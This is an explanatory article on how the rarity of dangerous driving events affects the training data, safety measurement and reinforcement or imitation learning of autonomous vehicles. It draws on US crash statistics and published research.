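# Rare dangerous events in autonomous driving: training data, safety evaluation and safe reinforcement learning

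## Which driving events are rare, which are dangerous, and how often they occur

An autonomous car, or self-driving car, uses software to steer, brake and accelerate. Its makers produce much of that software by machine learning, fitting a neural network to recordings of a large amount of driving. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so the recordings contain few of the events that determine whether the car is safe. According to figures in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), one person dies on American roads for about every 84 million miles that vehicles travel. Researchers have therefore had to ask what a network learns when such events hardly appear in its data, and how to measure failures that almost never happen. A related line of work, safe reinforcement learning, trains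 the software under an explicit limit on harm.

### How a car learns to drive, and how people test it

A driving policy is the function that maps what a car perceives to what it does next. Older systems split this job into separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, while an "end-to-end" system uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. In its task, the network receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a command to go left, right or straight on. It must return the car's path over the next five seconds, as 20 points a quarter of a second apart.

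Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of recorded drivers. It uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the recording. For a path, this is typically the average distance in metres between the predicted points and the points the driver passed through. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over a great many examples. A plain distance loss doesn't account for danger, so an error of half a metre to the right counts the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist.

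Reinforcement learning (RL) has no recording to copy. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and collects a numerical reward, for instance a little for each metre of progress and a large negative amount for a collision. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write both kinds of training as one problem:

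$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[f_{\theta}(x)], \qquad \text{gradient} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta} f_{\theta}(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $x$ a piece of driving, $P$ the distribution these pieces are sampled from, and $f$ the reward (or the negative loss). The gradient is an average over $n$ sampled pieces. If $P$ is ordinary traffic, each type of situation appears in that average about as often as it occurs on the road, and the "curse of rarity" in the title starts from this fact.

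A finished policy can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded path, or with paths that human raters have scored, but the car never drives the plan. A closed-loop test carries out the plan on a road or in a simulator, so a small error changes what the car faces next. Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, but their results track closed-loop results only loosely. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between one driving model's open-loop distance error and its closed-loop score in simulated scenarios. Larger errors tended to go with lower scores, as expected, but the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

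Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. For one car behind another in the same lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{behind}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), 30 metres behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second, has a TTC of 6 seconds. The measure can mislead when both cars travel at the same speed, because the formula then predicts no collision. Two cars travelling five metres apart at 67 mph have an infinite TTC until the front driver brakes.

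### Rare, dangerous, novel, difficult

Discussions of self-driving cars often run these four words together, and it helps to fix each one.

A type of situation is *rare* if its exposure (the number of times it occurs per mile or hour of ordinary driving) is low. Its *danger* is the probability of a collision per encounter multiplied by the severity of that collision. Exposure depends mostly on traffic, but danger also depends on the driver. A situation is *novel* relative to a particular body of experience if that experience contains nothing much like it. It is *difficult* if a competent driver, with the information available at the time, often chooses the wrong action.

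| Event | Rare? | Dangerous? | Novel? | Difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flock of birds on the road | Yes | Rarely, unless the car overreacts | No | Yes, for the sensors |
| A child running out from behind a parked car | Yes | Very | No | Before the child appears |
| A routine cut-in on a motorway | No | Slightly, per encounter | No | No |
| An object no driver has met before | Yes | Depends on the object | Yes | Often not |

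Xu and colleagues use a flock of birds as one example of unusual driving. Most flocks take off, and much of the danger comes from the car's own response, such as an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. Xu and colleagues point out that time to collision (TTC) is hard to compute for a flock, which has no fixed outline and no single course.

Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 20 mph, the car needs about 14 metres and stops in time. From 30 mph, it would need nearly 25 metres, and it hits the child at about 28 mph. Whether the same event is a near miss or a potentially fatal collision therefore depends on how fast the driving policy approaches. Braking is obviously correct once the child is visible. The hard decision is how fast to drive several seconds earlier, when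 only the parked cars suggest a risk and time to collision (TTC) cannot be computed because no other road user is visible.

The routine cut-in, in which another car moves into the gap ahead, is easy and familiar, and a motorway driver meets it constantly. It still matters, because the failure probability per mile adds up over all types of situation:

$$p_{\text{mile}} = \sum_i (\text{exposure}_i) \times (\text{failure probability per encounter}_i)$$

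In an invented example, a cut-in occurs every 20 miles and the policy crashes in one of every 10 million cut-ins, so cut-ins contribute 5 crashes per billion miles. A child runs into the road once every 200,000 miles and the policy crashes in one of every 1,000 such encounters, which also contributes 5 crashes per billion miles. The totals are equal because an encounter with a child is 10,000 times as likely to end in a crash but happens 10,000 times less often.

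A person rarely needs to identify an object that no driver has met before, because they can stop or go round it if it is in the lane and drive on if it is on the verge. The same object may be very hard to handle for a network that recognises only the categories in its training data, so difficulty, like danger, depends partly on the policy.

Published collections of "long-tail" driving mix these properties. To compare the rarity of several datasets, Xu and colleagues had a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, give each scene a "rarity score" from 0 to 100. They told the model to consider complexity and risk along with long-tail factors, so a high score may mean that a scene looks risky or complicated rather than that cars seldom encounter it. The dataset of Wagner and colleagues includes road closures, accidents and construction zones, but also night driving, which is common, and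 overtaking above 100 km/h, which is ordinary on many motorways. The common feature of such scenes is presumably that earlier datasets contain few of them.

### Rare for one car, daily for a fleet

Exposure is a rate per mile, so the expected number of events is that rate multiplied by the miles driven. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 3.29 trillion vehicle miles for that year and 309 million registered vehicles, or about 10,600 miles per vehicle. At that mileage, a situation that occurs once in a million miles would happen to an average car about once in 94 years. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would encounter it once a day on average. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. A private driver may have an awkward encounter with a stopped school bus only once in several years, while a robotaxi operator whose cars all run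 the same software may have to deal with one every week.

An event that is rare per mile can still happen every day across a fleet as large as all the vehicles in the United States. American vehicles travel about 465 million miles for each pedestrian death, but NHTSA counts 19 pedestrian deaths a day, along with 196 injured pedestrians and 107 road deaths in total.

### Two meanings of "the tail"

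The long tail here means the many types of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of driving. If 5,000 such types each occurred once per million miles, a car would meet one of them every 200 miles on average. The size of that share depends on how rare a situation must be to count; Xu and colleagues put it at about 0.03% of the miles in one set of Waymo's logs.

Statisticians and financial engineers also speak of the tail of a distribution of outcomes. If we rank all of a driving policy's trips by the harm that resulted, the most harmful trips form the tail. Tail risk is how harmful and how likely those outcomes are, whatever situation they arose in.

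Liu and Feng observe that the "long-tail challenge" has no clear definition and usually means scenarios that are both improbable and safety-critical. This usage combines two tails, rare scenarios and rare bad outcomes, which need not overlap. In a set of 10,000 encounters, for example, 9,990 might be motorway cut-ins and ten might be flocks of birds. If the driving policy gets past every flock but crashes in two of the cut-ins, all the bad outcomes come from the most common scenario. Collecting more footage of birds would not address those crashes.

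Human crash statistics support the same conclusion, though less clearly. According to NHTSA, crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of road deaths in 2024 and speeding-related crashes for 29%, with some deaths in both groups. Among passenger vehicle occupants who died and whose restraint use was known, 48% wore no seat belt or child restraint. These categories describe what people did, so they cannot prove that the surrounding traffic was ordinary, and meeting an oncoming drunk driver is rare. But alcohol or speed can lead to a death on an ordinary bend that thousands of cars take every day. A self-driving car does not drink, but it can still make a mistake in ordinary traffic, such as braking half a second late behind another car.

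### Crash rates beside the size of the datasets

The latest full year of official American crash data is 2024. Dividing NHTSA's counts by the miles travelled gives these rates:

| Event, United States, 2024 | Number | Rate | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 1.88 per million miles | 533,000 |
| Injury crash | 1,676,700 | 0.51 per million miles | 1.96 million |
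| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 91 million |
| Death | 39,254 | 1.19 per 100 million miles | 84 million |

The death rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, and the agency's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

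Figures for less serious crashes need more care because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces an NHTSA estimate that 10.9 million vehicles were involved in police-reported crashes in 2024. A vehicle was therefore in one such crash per 301,000 miles, compared with one per 533,000 miles if each crash is counted only once. The NSC estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in total, a little over twice the number reported to the police. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PAVE*, cite a higher rate of about 26 crashes per million miles from SHRP2, a study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors. Estimates of the human crash rate thus vary more than tenfold, and only the count of deaths is nearly complete.

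Public training datasets are small compared with all of these numbers except the last. Li and colleagues list hours and average speeds for several datasets, and multiplying the two gives the miles. The hours for the three largest come from *ReDrive* (2026) and *UniPlanner* (2025), two papers on training driving models. For these three, the table assumes an average speed of 20 mph, close to the averages of the other large datasets. The last column applies the national rate of one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles for a single vehicle.

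| Dataset | Hours | Average speed | Miles | Expected police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 11 mph | 63 | 0.0002 |
| Waymo end-to-end (WOD-E2E) | 12 | 13 mph | 156 | 0.0005 |
| PAVE | 140 | 22 mph | 3,100 | 0.01 |
| Waymo Motion | 570 | 19 mph | 10,600 | 0.04 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 1,000 | 20 mph (assumed) | 20,000 | 0.07 |
| nuPlan | 1,200 | 20 mph (assumed) | 24,000 | 0.08 |
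| NVIDIA PhysicalAI | 1,700 | 20 mph (assumed) | 34,000 | 0.11 |

The seven datasets total roughly 92,000 miles. At the national rates, that distance would produce about 0.3 police-reported crashes, and it would take about 900 collections of that size to expect one death. The comparison is rough because the national rates cover every kind of road and driver, whereas much of this recording took place at city speeds, and Waymo picked the 12 hours of its end-to-end set for their unusual content. An error of a factor of three could raise the expected number of crashes to about one, but a death would still be very unlikely.

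Autonomous driving companies hold far more driving data than they publish. Xu and colleagues searched one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. An average human driver would have about 21 police-reported crashes over that distance, but we would expect a death in only one of 13 sets of that size.

The driving in public datasets is also repetitive. Wagner and colleagues report that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. *TaCarla* (2026), a paper introducing a rival simulated dataset, similarly reports that the car only moves forward in a large part of nuPlan.

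Liu and Feng argue that a policy needs near misses as well as crashes in its training data, because training has to compare the actions that avoided a crash with those that failed to. They add that part of a crash recording may be useless for this comparison, since the situation may not become critical until a road user makes a dangerous move. Near misses are more common than crashes, which eases the shortage of data, but someone still has to find them in several million miles of mostly uneventful driving.

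## Why rare events are hard to learn from and hard to count

The same statistical limit affects both measuring how often a driving policy fails and training it to fail less often. It is easiest to see when counting failures.

### The error of a count

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, where a trial may be a mile, a trip or an encounter with a pedestrian. The plain estimate of $p$ is the number of failures divided by $n$. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

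$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends on how many failures occur, however many trials pass without one. For a failure probability of one in a million:

| Expected failures | Relative error | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 million |
| 4 | 50% | 4 million |
| 100 | 10% | 100 million |
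| 10,000 | 1% | 10 billion |

If a policy fails once in a million trials, a test of 10,000 trials will record no failures 99% of the time. A policy that fails ten times as often would also record none 90% of the time. A count of zero therefore does little to distinguish the two policies, even though an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million for the safer one.

A record of crashes and non-crashes limits how precisely any statistical method can estimate the crash probability. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) derive this limit from Fisher information, which measures how much each observation narrows down an unknown quantity. If the crash probability per time step is $p$ and the record covers $n$ independent time steps, the relative error of an unbiased estimate is at least $1/\sqrt{np}$. They put $p$ between one in a billion and one in a million. At the lower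 end, reducing the error to 10% takes at least 100 billion independent time steps, and successive moments of driving are far from independent.

Li, Cao and colleagues propose to get around this limit by counting near misses as well, but their calculation then estimates the combined rate of crashes and near misses instead of the crash rate. Suppose 100 million trials contain 100 crashes and 9,900 near misses. The combined rate has a relative error of 1%. Converting it to the crash rate $p$ requires knowing what share of those 10,000 events are crashes. The only evidence for that share is the 100 crashes, so the error in $p$ is still 10%. Near misses would improve the estimate if the share were known from another source. Li, Cao and colleagues describe the link between near misses and crashes as uncertain, since many encounters with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely.

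The number of trials needed under this rule grows as cars improve. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commercial planners fail far less often than standard driver models. If $p$ falls tenfold, the same relative accuracy takes ten times as many trials. Comparing two versions of a policy takes even more. Detecting a 20% reduction in failures at two standard errors requires about 180 failures from the old version and 144 from the new one. If the old version fails once in a million trials, that means 180 million trials of each. Training is in effect a long series of such comparisons between slightly different policies.

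### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng turn this difficulty into a theorem about gradients. They divide all pieces of driving into normal events $A$ and critical events $B$, and write $\rho$ for the share of $B$ in ordinary traffic, for instance one in a million. Let $Y_i$ be the gradient that the $i$-th piece of driving gives for one of the network's parameters, and let $\mu$ be the true average gradient. They compare two estimates of $\mu$:

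$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{I}_B(x_i)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_B$ is 1 for a critical piece and 0 for a normal one, so the second estimator keeps the critical gradients, replaces every normal gradient with zero and still divides by $n$.

Their Theorem 1 begins with the assumption that normal data has an average gradient of zero. Both estimators are then correct on average, and the variance of $\mu_2$ is never larger than that of $\mu_1$. A second assumption is that squared gradients are on average as large in normal data as in critical data. It follows that

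$$\text{Var}(\mu_1) \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \, \text{Var}(\mu_2)$$

This follows from the variance of a single sample, which is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$ with all the data and $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$ with critical data only. The second expression is at most $\rho$ times the first, so if one piece in a million is critical, discarding the normal data reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million.

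In the journal version (*Nature Communications*, June 2024), Liu and Feng define rarity as $-\log_{10}\rho$, so a $\rho$ of one in a million has a rarity of 6. They say the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, which means in proportion to $1/\rho$ because rarity is a logarithm. They also argue that the size of the imbalance matters, not whether the distribution is long-tailed. They write that existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one.

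### What the theorem leaves unsolved

The proof implies that the variance of $\mu_2$ shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, since under the second assumption it is at most $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/n$. This contradicts the journal version's remark that rarity hardly affects the variance of $\mu_2$, on which its account of growing variance depends. The variance of $\mu_1$ stays near $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/n$ however rare the critical events become, but the signal shrinks because $\mu$ equals $\rho$ times the average critical gradient. The 2022 preprint comes closer to the real difficulty when it mentions a low signal-to-noise ratio.

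Suppose squared gradients average 1 in both kinds of data, normal gradients average 0 and critical gradients average 0.5. With $\rho$ at one in a million, $\mu$ is 0.0000005. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 400 trillion samples with $\mu_1$ and 400 million with $\mu_2$. The second number is a million times smaller, consistent with the theorem. But those 400 million samples contain only 400 critical ones, and developers still have to find them. The relative error of $\mu_2$ in this example is $2/\sqrt{n\rho}$, which is the counting rule with an extra factor for the variation among critical gradients.

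Discarding normal data therefore removes noise without adding information about danger. Samples from $B$ remain scarce unless developers draw them more often than they occur in traffic. If half of the training samples were critical and fairly represented the dangers of real roads, 800 samples would be enough in the example above, with importance sampling used to weight them by their true frequency. Later papers tend to use "the curse of rarity" to mean simply this scarcity. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) uses it to mean that safety-critical events occur too infrequently for data-driven algorithms to model them and generalise.

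How well the first assumption holds depends on the task. Liu and Feng illustrate it with safety testing, in which they train simulated background vehicles to challenge the car under test. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, says the team removes information that isn't safety-critical when it trains these vehicles. Uneventful traffic adds little to this training because the vehicles' only purpose is to create dangerous encounters.

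A driving policy is different, because it learns from uneventful traffic how to keep its lane and when to pull away from a junction. Liu and Feng allow the average normal gradient to differ slightly from zero, as long as normal data contributes much less in total than critical data. When $\rho$ is one in a million, this condition is strict. If the average normal gradient were a thousandth of the average critical gradient, normal driving would still contribute 1,000 times as much in total. A policy trained on $B$ alone would lose that contribution, and might well handle emergencies but drive badly the rest of the time.

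Liu and Feng justify the second assumption on the grounds that a network's parameters start at random values, so early gradients are roughly independent of how dangerous the scene is. This becomes doubtful later in training, because ordinary examples should produce small gradients once the network reproduces ordinary driving well. If $\rho$ is one in a million and those gradients are a thousandth the size of critical ones, discarding the ordinary examples only halves the variance. The million-to-one ratio therefore describes the start of training better than the later stage, when developers are trying to remove the last few failures.

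### Why near misses belong with crashes

The theorem also requires $B$ to contain everything that contributes to the average gradient, so Liu and Feng want it to include near misses as well as crashes. A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong without the near misses.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning (RL), the gradient from one sample is the return (the total reward of an episode) multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$, the direction that makes the chosen action $a$ more probable under the policy $\pi$. Suppose a child steps into the road. The policy brakes with probability 0.9 and avoids the child, or drives on with probability 0.1 and crashes. For a parameter that controls the tendency to brake, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is 0.1 after braking and −0.9 after driving on. The table gives three ways to score these outcomes, all with a crash scoring 100 points less than a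 near miss.

| Return after near miss | Return after crash | Gradient from near misses | Gradient from crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | −90 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The total is always 9, so the training program makes braking more likely. If $B$ held only crashes, the estimate would be 9, 0 or 8.1, depending on where the designer set the zero of the scale. In the second row, where the estimate is 0, the policy would learn nothing. The problem is simpler in imitation learning, because a crash recording shows actions that a policy should not copy.

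Defining $B$ by the state the car is in is therefore safer than defining it by how the encounter ended. Liu and Feng do this in their testing work, where $B$ consists of safety-critical states. A wider $B$ also supplies more data. Li, Cao and colleagues note that the SHRP2 study recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. If crashes and near-crashes are equally informative about which action to take, having ten times as many events cuts the relative error of the gradient by a factor of about three.

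### How large the penalty for a crash must be

RL designers can try to compensate for the rarity of crashes by making the penalty for one very large. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) examine how this affects training in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In their example of an overtaking manoeuvre, an accident has a return of $-r$, and every other attempt has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes.

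If accidents have probability $p$ and penalty $r$, they lower the average return by $pr$. When $pr$ is far below 1, the policy with the highest average return may be a reckless one that completes more overtakes. Suppose reckless driving completes one more overtake in every 100 attempts, changing the return of that attempt from −1 to 1 and raising the average return by 0.02. With a penalty of 1,000, reckless driving would have the higher average return until it caused 20 additional accidents per million attempts. With a penalty of 10 million, that limit would fall to two per billion.

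Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that to keep the accident probability at or below $p$, the designer must set $r$ well above $1/p$. The exact threshold is the gain from recklessness divided by $p$, so a smaller penalty is enough when there is little to gain, but it still rises as $1/p$. Their Lemma 3 gives the cost in variance:

$$\text{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \approx pr^2$$

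When $r$ exceeds $1/p$, $pr^2$ also exceeds $1/p$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^7$, the first term is 100 million and the second is about 121, so the variance is close to 100 million and the standard deviation is about 10,000. By comparison, returns between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1.

In training, a batch of 10,000 attempts would contain no accident 99% of the time, and the gradient would then reflect only smoothness and successful overtaking. When an accident does occur, it lowers the batch's average return by 1,000 and outweighs everything else. Many training programs cap the size of each update to prevent sudden jumps, but the cap also weakens the penalty the designer chose.

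The relative error of the accident term is a better measure of how hard learning is than the large variance, because dividing all rewards by 10 million would make the variance tiny without changing which policy is best. This relative error is $\sqrt{pr^2/n}$ divided by $pr$, which simplifies to $1/\sqrt{np}$ and so doesn't depend on the penalty $r$. Raising $r$ changes the weight of an accident relative to a completed overtake in the training objective, but it adds no information about how to avoid accidents. It also breaks the second assumption of Liu and Feng's theorem, because crash gradients become much larger than normal ones. Nearly all the variance comes from the crashes, so filtering out normal data hardly reduces it.

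Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a learner must run $1/p$ episodes on average before it meets an accident, and they treat this as a lower bound for any algorithm that optimises the average return. The bound holds if the learner samples ordinary episodes and learns about danger only from accidents. An untrained policy crashes often, so accidents become scarce only as the policy improves. The 2016 paper proposes enforcing safety through hard constraints outside the learned policy.

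### What baselines and critics change

Most current RL methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the raw return, so that an action gets credit only for doing better or worse than usual. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and often removes much of its noise. But a single constant baseline barely reduces the noise from accidents. In the example above, the average return is around −10, and subtracting that from an accident's return of −10,000,000 makes no practical difference.

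A critic, a second network that estimates the expected future reward from each state, can help more. Suppose that in one episode in 10,000 the policy pulls into a gap that is too small, and that one in 100 of these moves ends in a crash, depending on whether the driver behind is paying attention. The crash probability per episode is again one in a million. Without a critic, the policy is penalized for pulling into the gap only when a crash follows. An accurate critic would lower its estimate by 100,000 (one hundredth of the penalty) every time the policy pulled into the gap, whether or not it crashed. The variance from this source would fall from 100 million to 1 million, and the policy would have 100 times as many events to learn from.

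The critic first has to learn that one such move in 100 ends in a crash. If it averages the outcomes of complete episodes, estimating this rate with an error of 10% takes about 10,000 of these moves, which take 100 million episodes to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised this objection to baselines in general, arguing that the high variance shifts from the return to the estimate of the baseline.

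The objection is weaker for the many critics that use temporal difference learning. These critics update their estimate for one state from their estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to end. Suppose, as a simplification, that a crash requires six successive steps towards danger, each with a probability of one in ten. Estimating the crash probability with a 10% error by counting crashes takes 100 million episodes. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying them gives the same accuracy with about 5,400 short observations of each step, or 32,400 in total.

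Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a result of this kind for systems with a finite number of states. Averaging complete episodes can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of states, while a version of temporal difference learning that solves for all the values at once needs an amount that grows no faster than the cube of that number. The proof assumes the system moves mostly between neighbouring states and the data starts from every state reasonably often.

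Ordinary driving doesn't meet the condition about starting states. In the six-step illustration, only one episode in 100,000 reaches the last step, so a car that always starts from normal traffic gains nothing from splitting the problem up. When Cheng and Weare drew starting states from the system's natural distribution in their experiments, the error grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to give any answer. They also point out that the online form of temporal difference learning, which updates after each observation, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Their theorem shows what a critic could gain from starting in dangerous states, but it doesn't cover neural networks, so it doesn't establish how much a driving critic gains in practice.

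Another approach is to use faster simulators, which make a large $n$ practical. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a driving simulator, reports that RL for driving has become more promising as simulation throughput has improved. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, an episode lasts about 25 seconds, so 100 million episodes amount to about 79 years of continuous driving. Many simulated cars running in parallel can drive that much, but a policy with a tenth of the failure probability would need ten times as many episodes for the same relative accuracy.

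## How imbalanced data distorts policies learned by imitation

Imitation learning avoids much of the noise that rare crashes cause in reinforcement learning (RL), because every recorded moment supplies an action to copy. Imbalanced data still distorts the resulting policy through at least five mechanisms.

### Rare errors barely change the average loss

Suppose unusual scenarios make up 0.03% of the training data, the share that Xu and colleagues give for Waymo's logs. Suppose also that the policy's path is off by 1.0 metre in those scenarios and by 0.10 metres everywhere else. The average loss is then

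$$0.9997 \times 0.10 + 0.0003 \times 1.0 = 0.10027$$

If the policy drove as accurately in the unusual scenarios as in the ordinary ones, the loss would be 0.10000. The tenfold error raises the loss by only 0.27%, and reducing the error in ordinary driving by about a quarter of a millimetre would lower it as much as removing the extra error in the unusual scenarios. Developers watching the loss would probably miss the increase, since two training runs that start from different random values can easily differ by more. If the 0.03% consists of 100 equally common types of scenario, a tenfold error in one of them raises the loss by 0.0027%.

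These numbers depend on the choice of loss. With squared errors, the same unusual scenarios would raise the average by about 3%. A network can still learn from scenarios that make up a small share of the loss. A large one may have enough capacity to fit both the ordinary and the unusual recordings, but it may not have seen enough unusual ones to handle the next. The low weight does the most damage when the network has to give up accuracy on some scenarios to gain it on others, or when developers stop training as soon as the average levels off.

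Averaging can also produce unsafe paths when drivers respond differently to the same situation. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a recorded path is only one driver's response to one situation. If half of all drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the single path with the lowest mean squared error runs straight into the branch. On an empty road, drivers mostly do the same thing, so averaging is harmless. Many newer planners avoid this error by proposing several paths and ranking them, but the ranking must put the safe paths first.

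### Small errors lead to states that nobody recorded

A policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it ends up in a position that careful drivers are rarely in, so it has few examples of how to steer back. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this difference between the inputs a policy receives in use and those in its training data. Even on the most ordinary road, such states may be rare or absent in the recordings because the recorded drivers avoided them. A worse driver would encounter them often.

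Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that these errors compound. Their bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the time horizon, the number of decisions in the task. A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose that in familiar states the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that after a mistake it never recovers and loses one point at every remaining step. Its expected loss is at most

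$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon \,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a policy makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds and errs once in 1,000 decisions, the bound on its expected loss is about 5 points. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1 points. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds doubles that loss to 0.2 points but quadruples the bound to about 20.

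A car that gets back on course within five steps would lose at most 0.5 points over the ten seconds, and its loss would grow in proportion to the horizon. Quadratic growth therefore applies to mistakes that the policy cannot undo. Rare scenarios can make the problem worse because the policy makes more mistakes in them and has less time to recover. Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* re-examines the common view that the amount of data plain imitation needs grows with the square of the horizon.

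The classic remedy is to record the states missing from the expert's demonstrations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduce DAgger. The learner drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reached, and the learner trains again with these examples added to the data. They tested it on steering in a racing game, where a human supplied the actions. Letting a partly trained policy drive into dangerous situations is less acceptable on a public road.

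Extra training on expert demonstrations can raise a model's open-loop accuracy while making it drive worse. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report an example in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a network trained on images and text that then learns to output driving plans. They gave it extra training on expert demonstrations of one scenario, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Its open-loop collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579, but when it drove in simulation, the share of runs in which it hit the pedestrian also rose, from 35.6% to 74.9%. Training in which the model drove and its own plans determined what happened next brought that share down to 12.3%.

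Covariate shift is a likely reason for AutoVLA's reversal, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The same kind of open-loop training reduced the share of runs with a collision from 43.6% to 9.8% for ReCogDrive, another vision-language-action model.

### Cues that usually accompany the right action

A network can lower its loss by using any input that predicts the driver's action, even one that did not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this problem in 2019 under the name causal confusion. For example, if a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, a network that sees the light can learn to brake when it is on, and its predictions will match the recordings almost perfectly. But when the network drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake.

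In the same year, Codevilla and colleagues described a similar failure in which cars stop and then stay stopped. Suppose a recording at ten frames a second includes a 30-second wait at a red light. The driver stays still in 299 frames and pulls away in one. A policy that follows the rule "if stationary, remain stationary" is right 99.7% of the time without using any information about the light. Guan and colleagues warn that policies using such shortcuts may score well in open-loop tests, because the test keeps supplying the recorded car's speed.

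The imbalance matters because only in unusual scenes does a cue appear without the actual cause of the expert's action, or the cause without the cue. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) created such scenes for *Fail2Drive* in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They paired routes that share a location and traffic but differ in one deliberate change to the standard scenario. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of a driving score and the success rate, and runs from 0 to 100.

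Roadworks gave the clearest results. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, scored 100 on the standard layout but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed it. Both policies had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a familiar marker of roadworks rather than to the blockage itself.

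The same shortcut causes unnecessary manoeuvres. PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in the adjacent lane and for a mailbox on the centre line, although neither was in its path. The researchers think the mailbox resembled a traffic cone in size and position. An average loss over standard CARLA scenarios would not expose this error, because cones in those scenarios nearly always require a lane change.

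### Recordings seldom show what a crash costs

The recorded drivers mostly avoided crashes, so their data shows which actions they took but rarely what would have happened if they had acted differently. A loss that measures only distance from the driver's path can't supply this missing information. If a driver passed a parked car with 20 centimetres to spare, a path 30 centimetres closer would scrape the car, but it has the same loss as a path 30 centimetres further away.

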